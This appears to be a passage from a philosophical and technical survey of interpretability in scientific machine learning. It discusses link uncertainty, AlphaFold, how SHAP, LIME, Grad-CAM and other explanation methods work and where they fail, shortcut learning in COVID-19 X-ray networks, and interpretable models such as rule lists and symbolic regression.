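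Cancer researchers use machine learning for at least two goals. One is to explain a cancer by its mechanism, which means identifying the molecules involved and how they act on one another. The models that perform best tend to use very many variables, and biologists can't translate the relations among those variables into an organised mechanism they can grasp. Ratti thinks this impairs tracking, because biologists cannot tell whether the model meets their standards for an explanation. The second goal is to sort tumours into molecular types. Here biologists can compare the model's groups with clinical and laboratory measurements, so they don't need to be able to follow the model.

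Ratti also warns that a tool that serves some goals well and others poorly may change which goals scientists pursue. I find this more troubling for the optimists than any concern about trust.

Molecular biologists have traditionally tried to discover mechanisms. If their best new tools can only classify and predict, they may come to value classification and prediction more, without ever deciding that mechanisms matter less.

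### Understanding with an opaque model

Boge argues that prediction is rarely scientists' final goal. In medicine, the ultimate aim is to save lives, and people may explain a model so that patients will accept a more reliable treatment. In science, he thinks, the ultimate aim is to understand phenomena, even when a particular model only cleans data or makes forecasts. Whether an opaque model can help with that understanding has long been disputed.

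Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that opacity is not the main obstacle to understanding. Her main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of actor occupy a grid, and each actor wants at least 30% of its neighbours to be of its own kind. An actor with eight neighbours stays put if three are of its kind, but moves to the nearest empty square if only two are. The moves continue until every actor is content. The grid ends up segregated, although no actor wanted to live in a segregated neighbourhood.

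Schelling first ran his segregation model with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard, and others have since programmed it in many ways. Someone using the model to learn about segregation does not need to know which version produced the result or how each coin moved. Sullivan calls such gaps in knowledge implementation black boxes and considers many of them harmless. Similarly, a climate scientist whose program computes 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 does not need to know which of two standard procedures it uses, since both give 120.

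When Schelling introduced his model, nobody had shown that preferences about neighbours drive people's decisions to move, so the model gave only a how-possibly explanation of segregation. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence connecting a model to its target phenomenon "link uncertainty". Tests in the early 1990s reduced it somewhat by providing limited evidence that such preferences are one real cause. If the evidence had instead shown that institutional racism or individual prejudice caused all segregation, the model would have explained none of it, even though it would have been just as easy to follow.

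Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque.

- One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know a lot about how the appearance of a mole relates to melanoma, so link uncertainty is low. The network can help them understand why a particular mole calls for a biopsy, at least on white skin, which made up most of the training images.
- Deep Patient, which predicts diseases from medical records, has more link uncertainty. It did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test says little about a patient. This suggests that the network relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, and not only on signs of disease.
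- The third network guessed from dating-site photographs whether people were gay or straight. Shown one person of each orientation, with five photographs of each, it picked correctly 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both faces and sexual orientation. But the network also responded to grooming and to how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones before birth. Here link uncertainty is vast.

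The three models are equally opaque but provide different amounts of understanding, so Sullivan concludes that link uncertainty makes the difference. She thinks clinical trials or long-term studies could reduce this uncertainty for Deep Patient. Meanwhile, researchers can use the model's patterns to form hypotheses to test, which Zednik and Boelsen call exploration.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart accept that the link matters but argue that opacity matters too. The three networks show that understanding can vary while opacity stays the same, but not what would happen if opacity were lower. Similarly, plants in three equally dry pots may grow differently depending on sunlight, but that doesn't mean water is unimportant.

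They also think neural networks are a poor match for Sullivan's harmless black boxes. The climate scientist can ignore how the program multiplies because everyone knows what multiplication is. Schelling chose his rule himself, and it fits in a sentence. Nobody has a comparable description of what a trained network computes. Even for 28-by-28-pixel black-and-white images of handwritten digits, there are about 10²³⁶ possible inputs, and no short rule determines which digit each one shows.

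Researchers also do not fully understand why networks do well on new data. Räz and Beisbart cite an experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels on a set of training images, so that there was no general pattern to learn. The networks learned the shuffled labels anyway, evidently by memorising them. Networks of the same kind that were trained on the correct labels classified new images well. Researchers still only partly understand why those networks found a general pattern when they could have memorised the labels instead.

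The dispute depends on what "understanding" means. Räz and Beisbart grant that an opaque network can suggest hypotheses, reveal correlations and add to people's objectual understanding of a subject. But they think explanatory understanding requires something close to an explanation of how a phenomenon actually occurs, which a network cannot supply if it may be succeeding for the wrong reasons. According to Boge and Mosig, Räz and Beisbart conclude that Sullivan's claim is tenable for a weak notion of understanding but false for a strong one.

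The two sides might not disagree about an actual model. Suppose a network diagnoses cancer from a stray mark on the scans. Sullivan would presumably say that the evidence linking the network to the disease is poor, while Räz and Beisbart would say that its users don't know which features it relies on. Finding the mark would solve both problems, and Räz and Beisbart argue that link uncertainty and ignorance of the model cannot be cleanly separated. Sullivan also wants researchers to check which parts of an image influenced the network, in case it recognises wolves by the snow behind them. Boge and Mosig say they largely agree with her if she always meant networks together with such checks. They also think Räz and Beisbart ask for too much, since researchers can find out which features a network uses without understanding how the whole network behaves.

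Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks both Sullivan's term and her comparison with Schelling are misleading, because Schelling started with a possible mechanism and lacked data, which is the reverse of the situation with a network. Jensen prefers the term "mechanism uncertainty", meaning that scientists do not know what causes the dependencies a network has found. He would class such networks as phenomenological models, which are well grounded in observations but do not explain them. The formula for dark matter halos is a model of roughly this kind, since it fits simulated halos well and nobody knows why. Jensen's description seems to fit Deep Patient better than Sullivan's does. It fits the dating-site network less well, because there the developers had a mechanism in mind and the data did not bear on it.

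In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that the word "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. They would do better to pursue that goal directly, since there may be other ways to reach it. This is good advice where the goal is a trustworthy output. The astronomers looking for asteroids needed to know whether the trails were real, and they checked by looking at the trails. The advice is less helpful where the goal is to understand a phenomenon and only the network has found the pattern, because a researcher then has to get the pattern out of the network, whether or not we call that interpretability.

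### AlphaFold

AlphaFold2 is a good test of these positions because it is very successful and very opaque. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. AlphaFold2 learned to predict that shape by training on about 170,000 experimentally determined structures.

A reliabilist would have few objections to AlphaFold2, which won the 2020 round of CASP by a wide margin. In this regular contest, research groups predict protein structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published. Biologists can also check important predictions in the laboratory. For goals such as choosing which part of a protein a drug might attach to, they can use a predicted structure much as they would use a measured one, with some caution about unusual proteins.

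AlphaFold's prediction does not show which parts of the chain fold first, what intermediate shapes they pass through or why some proteins misfold. Boge and Mosig distinguish two kinds of understanding. Biologists now understand the range of protein shapes better, which is objectual understanding, but AlphaFold has not helped them understand why proteins fold as they do.

Boge and Mosig count this against Sullivan, since a great deal of good evidence connects AlphaFold to real proteins and explanatory understanding still has not followed. Sullivan could reply that link uncertainty is low for the shapes of proteins but high for the process of folding, because nearly all the evidence concerns shapes. In that case, more measurements of finished shapes would not reduce the uncertainty about folding. Researchers would first need to find something in AlphaFold that corresponds to folding before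 they could gather evidence for the link, and the model's opacity makes that difficult.

Philosophers also disagree about whether AlphaFold's predictions are scientific knowledge before anyone has tested them. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) sets out three claims that cannot all be true:

1. AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge.
2. Predictions alone are not scientific knowledge unless they can be derived from established scientific principles.
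3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque.

The paper keeps the first two claims and gives up the third, drawing on the philosopher Alexander Bird's view that scientific knowledge need not be held by any individual. But keeping the second claim seems to require that AlphaFold's predictions follow from established principles even though nobody can see how.

There is some evidence that AlphaFold has partly learned the physics of protein folding. A protein settles into a shape with low energy, so in principle a physicist could predict the shape by calculating the energy of every possible one and choosing the lowest, but there are far too many to check. AlphaFold normally narrows the search by using related sequences from other species, in which correlated mutations suggest which parts of the protein touch. In 2022 James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov withheld those sequences. They gave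 AlphaFold a protein's own sequence along with candidate shapes, some nearly right and others badly wrong, and used its outputs, including its confidence, to rank the candidates. The rankings were as good as those of the best existing methods.

If AlphaFold had learned only to read correlated mutations, it should have had no information to work with. Roney and Ovchinnikov concluded that it had learned an approximation to the energy function, and that it normally uses the mutations to find the right region to search. But it may only have learned what real proteins tend to look like, which would also help it reject bad candidates. Even with a perfect energy function, biologists would know which shapes are stable but not the route by which a protein reaches its shape. Still, Roney and Ovchinnikov learned more by experimenting on the model than anyone could have learned from its predictions alone.

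## What does explaining a model after training tell a researcher?

Most post-hoc methods are standardised versions of the kind of experiment that Roney and Ovchinnikov ran on AlphaFold, and they work on almost any model. They differ in which inputs they change and how they summarise the results, so two methods can produce different explanations of the same prediction.

Suppose a network predicts the risk of heart disease from medical records, and only two entries affect its prediction, excess weight and sleep apnea (a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep). The network predicts a risk of 10% for a patient with neither condition, 20% for excess weight alone, 14% for apnea alone and 40% for both. A doctor whose patient has both conditions wants to know why the network predicts 40%.

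### How the methods work

Excess weight adds 10 points by itself and apnea adds 4, but together they add 30, so there is no obvious way to divide the increase between them. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem in game theory, which was how to divide a payoff fairly among players who had earned it together. SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, treats the inputs as players and the prediction as the payoff. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the prediction when it joins:

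φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of input i, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in the set S are present. The sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

Two inputs can join in only two orders, so each order has a weight of ½:

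- excess weight: ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (40 − 14) = 18
- apnea: ½ × (14 − 10) + ½ × (40 − 20) = 12

The two values add up to the full increase of 30 points.

The doctor can't use the 18 to predict how much losing weight would cut the patient's risk. Even the network's prediction would fall by 26 points without excess weight, to 14%, rather than by 18. Neither Shapley value measures an effect in patients, because the network has only found associations in records. Perhaps doctors mostly test for apnea in people who already have heart trouble, in which case treating the apnea might do little for the heart. Losing weight also tends to relieve apnea, so the two conditions may change together in a real patient, whereas the calculation changes them separately.

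Real records have far more inputs. Twenty inputs form more than a million sets, so the software has to work from a sample of them. A network also can't run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the resulting predictions. The answer therefore depends partly on who those patients are.

LIME explains a network's score for one case by fitting a linear formula to the network's scores for altered copies of that case. For an X-ray, the software divides the image into patches, blacks out random combinations of them and records the network's score for each copy. The formula predicts the score from the set of visible patches, and the fit gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each patch's coefficient is its attribution. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria,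 2026) used 1,000 altered copies for each explanation.

The heart patient has only four possible copies, and no linear formula fits all of them because the two conditions reinforce each other. If all four copies count equally, the best formula assigns 18 points to excess weight and 12 to apnea, the same as the Shapley values. LIME can also be set so that the copy with neither condition hardly counts, because it is least like the patient. The numbers then move towards 26 and 20, although the network is the same.

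Saliency maps are heat maps that show which parts of an image mattered to a prediction. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how fast the score changes when each pixel changes slightly. If the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is just the two weights. In a real network the gradient varies from place to place, and it may be close to zero at an important pixel because the score has already levelled off. The Integrated Gradients method therefore starts from a baseline, such as a black image, and gradually turns it into the real one:

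attribution of pixel j = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × average slope for pixel j along the way

where xⱼ is the pixel's value in the image and bⱼ its value in the baseline. The heart network shows the difference between the two methods if we let each condition vary smoothly from 0 (absent) to 1 (present):

risk = 10 + 10 × weight + 4 × apnea + 16 × weight × apnea

For the patient with both conditions, the gradient is 26 for excess weight and 20 for apnea. Integrated Gradients, starting from a patient with neither, gives 18 and 12.

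Grad-CAM, another type of saliency map, is common in medical imaging. It uses a coarse grid of features from one of the network's last layers. It weights each feature by how strongly the score depends on it, adds the weighted features and keeps only the positive values. In one of Chapagai and colleagues' networks, the grid had 10 by 10 cells for an image of 320 by 320 pixels, so a Grad-CAM map can indicate a region but not fine detail.

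A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would change the output. If the network flags everyone whose risk is above 25%, it would no longer flag the heart patient if either condition were removed. When several changes would work, the method usually picks the smallest, so someone has to decide how to measure the size of a change. For images, researchers can train another network to turn a picture of one class into a convincing picture of another.

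Lastly, a researcher can build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the whole network. The researcher runs the network on thousands of cases, trains a small decision tree or a set of if-then rules on its predictions instead of the true outcomes, and counts how often the surrogate agrees with the network on new cases. A tree with four branches reproduces the heart network exactly, but with hundreds of inputs, a small tree has to leave something out. It may also reach the same predictions using different inputs from the network's, as ProPublica's surrogate for COMPAS may have done by using race.

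| Method | Question it helps with | Answer for the heart patient |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, Integrated Gradients | How can we divide the rise above a baseline among the inputs? | Weight 18, apnea 12 |
| LIME | Which linear formula best imitates the network near this case? | Weight 18 to 26, apnea 12 to 20 |
| Gradient | How would the output respond to a slight change in each input? | Weight 26, apnea 20 |
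| Counterfactual | What change would take the output across a threshold? | Removing either condition |
| Surrogate tree | Which short set of rules imitates the network across many cases? | Four rules, one for each combination |

### Do the explanations describe the model?

Researchers can't check an explanation of a network with thousands of inputs against every prediction the network could make. They have had to find indirect ways to measure faithfulness, which is how correctly an explanation describes the model.

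Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, which should change a map of what the network relies on. They randomised all the weights at once, then cumulatively layer by layer, and then one layer at a time with the rest intact. The second test compares maps from a properly trained network with maps from one trained on images with shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names two methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, whose maps did not depend on the weights or the training data. Such maps can still look convincing because they may trace the outline of the object in the picture whatever the network has learned.

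*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it examined that leave the gradients unmodified do respond when a model's weights are randomised. A method that passes this test may still give inaccurate explanations.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) proves a more general limit on every attribution method with two properties that people had considered strengths of SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The first is completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the baseline. The second is linearity, meaning that if a model adds up a separate contribution from each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own contribution.

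Even in a model with one input, an attribution that satisfies completeness doesn't show whether a small change in the input would raise or lower the prediction. Suppose a network predicts risk from body weight alone, giving 30% for a patient of 100 kg and 20% on average. Completeness requires weight's attribution to equal the difference, 10 percentage points. But the predicted risk might be rising at 100 kg, or it might have peaked at 90 kg and be falling. The attribution is the same either way, although losing a little weight would lower the predicted risk in the first case and raise it in the second.

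With many inputs, the same problem arises for any class of models about as flexible as ordinary neural networks. For any two ways a model might respond to an input near the patient, someone can construct a pair of models that respond in those two ways and still receive the same attribution. Whatever rule a user adopts for reading the attributions, then,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting a behaviour in a model that has it, and specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly finding it absent in a model that doesn't. The best guarantee is no better than tossing a coin, which gives ½ for each.

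This result covers worst cases, and networks trained on real data might never resemble the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average cases. In a very simple family of one-input models, axⁿ − x with a chosen at random, the attribution had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could predict two things: whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. They checked the predictions by varying the input and running the network again. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image experiments may be a slightly unfair test, because they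 treated single pixels as inputs, and researchers usually care about larger regions.

They suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times. To find out whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the output, for instance, a researcher can keep changing the watermark. They calculate that, for a ten-pixel watermark and a network whose output cannot change too abruptly, a researcher using about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful dependence over 90% of the time and never report one that wasn't there.

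Researchers can also make a known change and see whether an explanation method finds it. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) used 100 pairs of examples that differed by one edit to test whether SHAP could identify the affected features inside a network. When the edit inserted something, SHAP ranked an affected feature above an unaffected one about 79% of the time. When the edit removed something, it did so 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This may be because SHAP has little to score once a feature is gone.

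Different methods often explain the same network differently. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME concentrated their attributions on the chest in the same X-rays. For a convolutional network, the standard type for images, the Grad-CAM and SHAP results correlated fairly well (0.66 to 0.79), while LIME correlated only weakly with either (0.06 to 0.45). For a vision transformer, a newer type, LIME and SHAP correlated moderately (0.51 to 0.62), and Grad-CAM correlated only weakly with either (0.08 to 0.22).

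Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. The gradient and the Shapley values differ for the heart patient because they measure different things, and each is correct for what it measures. But when methods disagree, a researcher who tries several and publishes the most plausible result can find support for more than one conclusion.

### Plausible explanations of wrong predictions

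Hospitals may show a heat map beside a prediction in the hope that doctors will notice when a network is relying on the wrong part of the image. In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the maps contain enough information for doctors to do this. They trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to recognise findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, then tested them on new patients from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, and between 47% and 66% of the findings it flagged were false alarms.

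Each map's score was the share of the attribution that fell on the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest occupied, so an even spread gives 1. The convolutional network's typical score was about 1.6 for both correct flags and false alarms. At the NIH, the score distinguished correct flags from false alarms no better than chance (0.484, where 0.5 is guessing), while the network's confidence reached 0.646. Adding the score to a detector based on confidence never improved it by more than 0.011 at any hospital.

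Using the maps made the convolutional network's error detector worse in Hanoi. Among equally confident predictions at the NIH, those whose maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong, whereas in Hanoi they were more often right. The detector was calibrated at the NIH, so it adjusted its scores in the wrong direction in Hanoi.

The maps may still have been faithful, and both networks passed the randomisation test. A false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, and a faithful map will highlight it. Before the method drops the negative values, the Grad-CAM values in this convolutional network add up to a fixed multiple of the network's score, apart from a constant. The map shows where the evidence was, but it isn't an independent check because it is made from the same evidence as the score.

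A radiologist might still notice something in a heat map that is lost in a single number, but Chapagai and colleagues did not test this. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites discouraging evidence from an earlier study, in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure with help from AI. When the AI was biased and came with explanations, the clinicians' accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

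### Are the faults conceptual?

Afroogh and colleagues argued in February 2026 that better methods will not fix explainable AI, because its faults are conceptual. One fault they identify is that an explanation of a large network cannot be both accurate and simple enough for its users to understand, because simplifying it that far leaves out or distorts what the network does.

A researcher can also confuse what a model relies on with what causes the phenomenon, as the scurvy network illustrated. An input that a model relies on may not even be correlated with the phenomenon. Suppose a network detects fever using a forehead thermometer that reads too high in warm rooms and a second thermometer on the wall. The network learns to subtract the effect of the room, so the wall thermometer correctly receives a large attribution, even though room temperature has nothing to do with who has a fever.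 Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. A scientist who saw only the attributions might investigate whether warm rooms cause fever.

The most ambitious argument, called the proxy model paradox, concerns using a second model to explain an opaque one. If the second model matches the first completely and faithfully, the first was interpretable after all and the second was unnecessary. If the match is incomplete, researchers don't know how the two are related, so they need a third model to explain that, then a fourth, and so on.

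I don't think the paradox works. If someone discovers that a network computes a short formula, that discovery makes the network readable, so it isn't superfluous. An incomplete match between the surrogate and the network doesn't require a third model either, because a researcher can count how often the two agree on new cases, and find out where the surrogate fails, without explaining the surrogate to anyone.

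The other two arguments are stronger, but they are mainly objections to particular uses. Afroogh and colleagues take the main purpose of explainable AI to be winning end users' trust, following DARPA, the US defence agency whose programme did much to establish the field. For that purpose, they would prefer experts to verify a system's outputs, much as doctors relied on trials of paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works. They accept that developers can use explanation methods to find bugs, and that attributions can at best be "hypothesis-generating hints" about causes. Such hints might be enough for a scientist looking for something to test.

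*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* had already answered many of the same criticisms. It grants that post-hoc explanations are approximations but points out that scientists routinely learn from models they know to be inexact. To do so, they need to state where the approximation holds and test what follows from it, an idea the paper calls bounded factivity. For example, a surrogate tree might match a network's predictions for 95% of patients under 60 but for far fewer older patients. A researcher who knows this can use the tree to form hypotheses about younger patients.

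The defence also compares how imperfectly an explanation fits a model with how imperfectly a readable model fits the world. This comparison is only limited reassurance, because a scientist who explains an opaque model has to worry about both mismatches. The paper acknowledges that it offers no way to measure whether an approximation is good enough. Still, it argues reasonably that a rough explanation can be useful to someone who intends to check it.

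### Catching models that use irrelevant cues

In 2020 many groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that these networks had learned to recognise where an image came from. They trained networks in the same way, with 408 images of COVID-19 patients from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 images of other patients, all from the NIH. Any difference between these two sets of sources would therefore help a network get the right answer.

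The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. This drop revealed a problem but not its cause, so DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the two sources.

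To test the markers directly, the researchers then swapped them between a positive and a negative image and measured the change in the predicted log-odds of COVID-19. The negative image's log-odds rose by 13.85, which multiplies the predicted odds of disease by about a million. The positive image's fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by nearly 300. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these changed the positive image's log-odds as much as the marker had, and only about four did so for the negative image. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image, where they tend to appear in the positive images, raised the log-odds by 6.57.

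DeGrave and colleagues also trained a pair of networks to turn negative images into positive ones and back, to provide counterfactual explanations. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and altered the edges. When the researchers gave the altered images to the original networks, the diagnosis reliably changed.

DeGrave and colleagues chose Expected Gradients partly because they believed that such methods are guaranteed to find the important pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem undermines that belief, since an input can receive an attribution of zero even when the output is sensitive to it. The theorem does not undermine the finding about the markers, because the researchers used the maps to choose what to swap and based the finding on the swaps themselves.

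Researchers still need to examine what a network relies on when they test it at new hospitals, because some shortcuts work there too. A network can recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-rays passed from front to back, almost anywhere, and either may be correlated with COVID-19 in several hospitals. A network that relied on them could pass an external test without detecting any disease.

Other researchers found similar problems in published models. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) examined three networks that scored above 0.93 out of 1 on COVIDx, a public collection of images, but did clearly worse on outside data. Clinicians reviewed 500 Grad-CAM maps and often found that they emphasized bones and soft tissue instead of the cloudy patches in both lungs typical of COVID-19.

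Researchers can also look for shortcuts without explaining the diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each detect one kind of irrelevant difference, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the positive images in a dataset from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. COVIDx contained both the sharpness and contrast shortcuts, while three datasets curated by medical professionals contained neither. This method is a good check for shortcuts that someone has already thought of, but heat maps can reveal ones that nobody has considered.

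Using heat maps to find a model's habit that recurs across many images, as with the COVID-19 maps, seems much easier than using them to identify individual mistakes, as Chapagai and colleagues wanted to do. But going through thousands of maps by eye is slow. Roscher and colleagues describe work by Sebastian Lapuschkin and others that groups similar heat maps automatically, so that a researcher can look at a few typical patterns.

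### Checking against known science and finding features to study

Scientists can also compare what a model relies on with what they already know, as Gambhir and colleagues require for any discovery. For chest X-rays, they already know where each disease appears. Chapagai and colleagues checked whether the brightest point of a convolutional network's Grad-CAM map fell within the area that radiologists had marked. It did for 96% of enlarged hearts at the NIH but only 5% of cases of pleural thickening (a thickened lining of the lungs) in Hanoi. In one set of 520 findings at Stanford, the point fell within the marked area 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for radiologists who marked a single point themselves.

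When an explanation conflicts with known science, it is hard to tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault. Afroogh and colleagues describe a language model that assigned scanning protocols to patients in neuroradiology. Researchers used Integrated Gradients to find the most important words in each request. The model did much worse when they deleted those words, so it did rely on them. But experts saw that the highlighted words often left out the clinically decisive ones. Either the model ignored the decisive words or Integrated Gradients missed their importance, and deleting the highlighted words could not show which.

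A third possibility is that the known science is incomplete, in which case an explanation may point to something worth studying. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* gives an example from type 2 diabetes. Lukas Klein and colleagues trained networks to recognise the disease in stained sections of human pancreas. Diabetes research has concentrated on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network relied more on two other kinds of hormone-producing cell and on nerve fibres.

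Attributions also drew the team's attention to the fat cells around the islets, the clusters in which the pancreas makes its hormones. Klein and colleagues measured the distance between fat cells and islets in patients with and without diabetes. After adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, they found that the fat cells were significantly closer to the islets in people with diabetes. They measured this difference in the tissue, so it would stand even if the attributions had misdescribed the network. The team suggested that substances released by the fat cells might affect how the islets work, which biologists would have to test by experiment.

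## What does a researcher gain from a model that is interpretable by design?

Researchers can read an interpretable model itself, so they don't have to check whether a separate explanation describes it correctly, as they would with an opaque network. They can go straight to asking whether the model is right about nature, and they can criticise it, correct it or do algebra with it. But the model has to stay small or take a restricted form, and researchers disagree about how much this reduces accuracy.

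### Models short enough to read

A sparse linear model multiplies a few inputs by fixed numbers, adds the results and ignores every other input. If the numbers are small integers, the model is a scoring system, and a doctor or judge can calculate the score on paper. Rudin gives an example, produced by a learning algorithm, that predicts whether police will arrest a released prisoner again within three years. Of its five lines, three each add a point for a different kind of arrest record, one adds a point for an age of 18 to 24 at release, and one subtracts a point for an age of 40 or over. A total of 0 corresponds to a risk of 26.9%, 1 to 50% and 2 to 73.1%, so each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

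An additive model replaces the fixed number for each input with a curve:

prediction = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Anyone can plot an additive model's curves and read them one at a time. A curve can show that the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, which a straight line can't. But a purely additive model can't represent inputs that reinforce each other. For the four kinds of patient in the heart-disease example, the network predicts risks of 10%, 20%, 14% and 40%, and the best-fitting additive model gives 6%, 24%, 18% and 36%. The additive model is off by 4 percentage points for each kind of patient, and more data would not reduce that error.

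Decision trees and lists of if-then rules handle such combinations easily. Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts none. On data from Broward County in Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. The algorithm that found it looks for the list with the lowest value of

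share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm will add a rule only if the rule corrects at least 1% of the cases.

Finding the best list or tree is a hard computing problem. CART, a standard program from 1984, chooses its questions by rules of thumb, so it can miss a tree that is smaller and more accurate. Rudin reports in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that newer programs find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

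Size matters because a tree with hundreds of nodes is no easier to understand than a black box, as Džeroski points out in *Artificial Intelligence for Science*. A smaller tree can also be more accurate. In one of his examples, a program given 50 labelled cases built a tree with 11 nodes that was right 81% of the time on new cases. When it was also given 2,076 unlabelled cases, which showed how the inputs were distributed, it built a tree with 9 nodes that was right 92% of the time.

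### Searching for a formula

In symbolic regression, the computer searches for the form of an equation as well as fitting the numbers in it, whereas in ordinary regression the researcher chooses the form.

Suppose we want to know how a planet's distance from the Sun is related to the time it takes to go round. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and its period is 1.881 years. For Jupiter the figures are 5.203 and 11.86. If the period is some power of the distance, the logarithms of the two will lie on a straight line, and the slope of the line is the power:

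slope = (log 11.86 − log 1.881) / (log 5.203 − log 1.524) = 0.7997 / 0.5333 ≈ 1.5

So the period is the distance to the power 1.5, or period² = distance³, which is Kepler's third law. Many other formulas also fit two planets, so Saturn, at a distance of 9.54, provides a test.

| Formula (P = period, a = distance) | Symbols | Mean squared error for Mars and Jupiter | Prediction for Saturn (actual period 29.5 years) |
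|---|---|---|---|
| P = 2.2 × a | 3 | 1.2 | 21.0 |
| P = 2.71 × a − 2.25 | 5 | 0 | 23.6 |
| P = a^1.5 | 3 | 0.00003 | 29.5 |

The second formula fits Mars and Jupiter perfectly, as a straight line through two points always will, but it is almost six years out for Saturn. A program that minimised only the error would choose it. Symbolic regression programs therefore also count length, traditionally by minimising

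error + penalty × number of symbols

With a penalty of 0.01 per symbol, Kepler's law scores about 0.03 and the straight line 0.05, so Kepler's law wins.

With more inputs and longer formulas, the computer needs an efficient way to search. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes PySR, a widely used program that breeds formulas much as a farmer breeds livestock:

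1. It starts with 40 separate populations of 1,000 short random formulas.
2. It picks a few formulas from a population at random and usually selects the best of them.
3. It copies the winner with a random change, such as a different symbol or a piece taken from another formula. The copy replaces the oldest formula in the population.
4. After many rounds, it simplifies the formulas and adjusts the numbers in them to fit the data better.
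5. It moves some formulas between populations and repeats the process, keeping a record of the most accurate formula of each length.

PySR simplifies formulas only occasionally because a useless formula can be one change away from a good one. For example, x × x − x × x equals zero, but changing one symbol turns it into x × x − x × y.

Symbolic regression produces a set of formulas, ranging from short and rough to long and accurate. *ASP-Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025), which applies the method to fluid mechanics, explains that a formula is kept only if no other is both shorter and more accurate. The scientist then chooses one, often by looking for the length at which the error suddenly drops.

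The search can miss a good formula. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) tested PySR and four other leading programs on 100,000 data points that followed an unknown curve exactly. A sixth program tried every formula up to a certain length, and its error fell sharply at seven symbols, with the formula 0.3989 × 0.6065^(x²). The two numbers are very close to 1/√(2π) and 1/√e, which makes it the bell curve of statistics. None of the other five found this formula, although Operon found a clumsier version with eleven symbols. Trying everything works only for short formulas, because the number of possibilities grows at least exponentially with length. Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) report in *ERBench* that every known method recovers fewer of the correct formulas as the formulas get longer.

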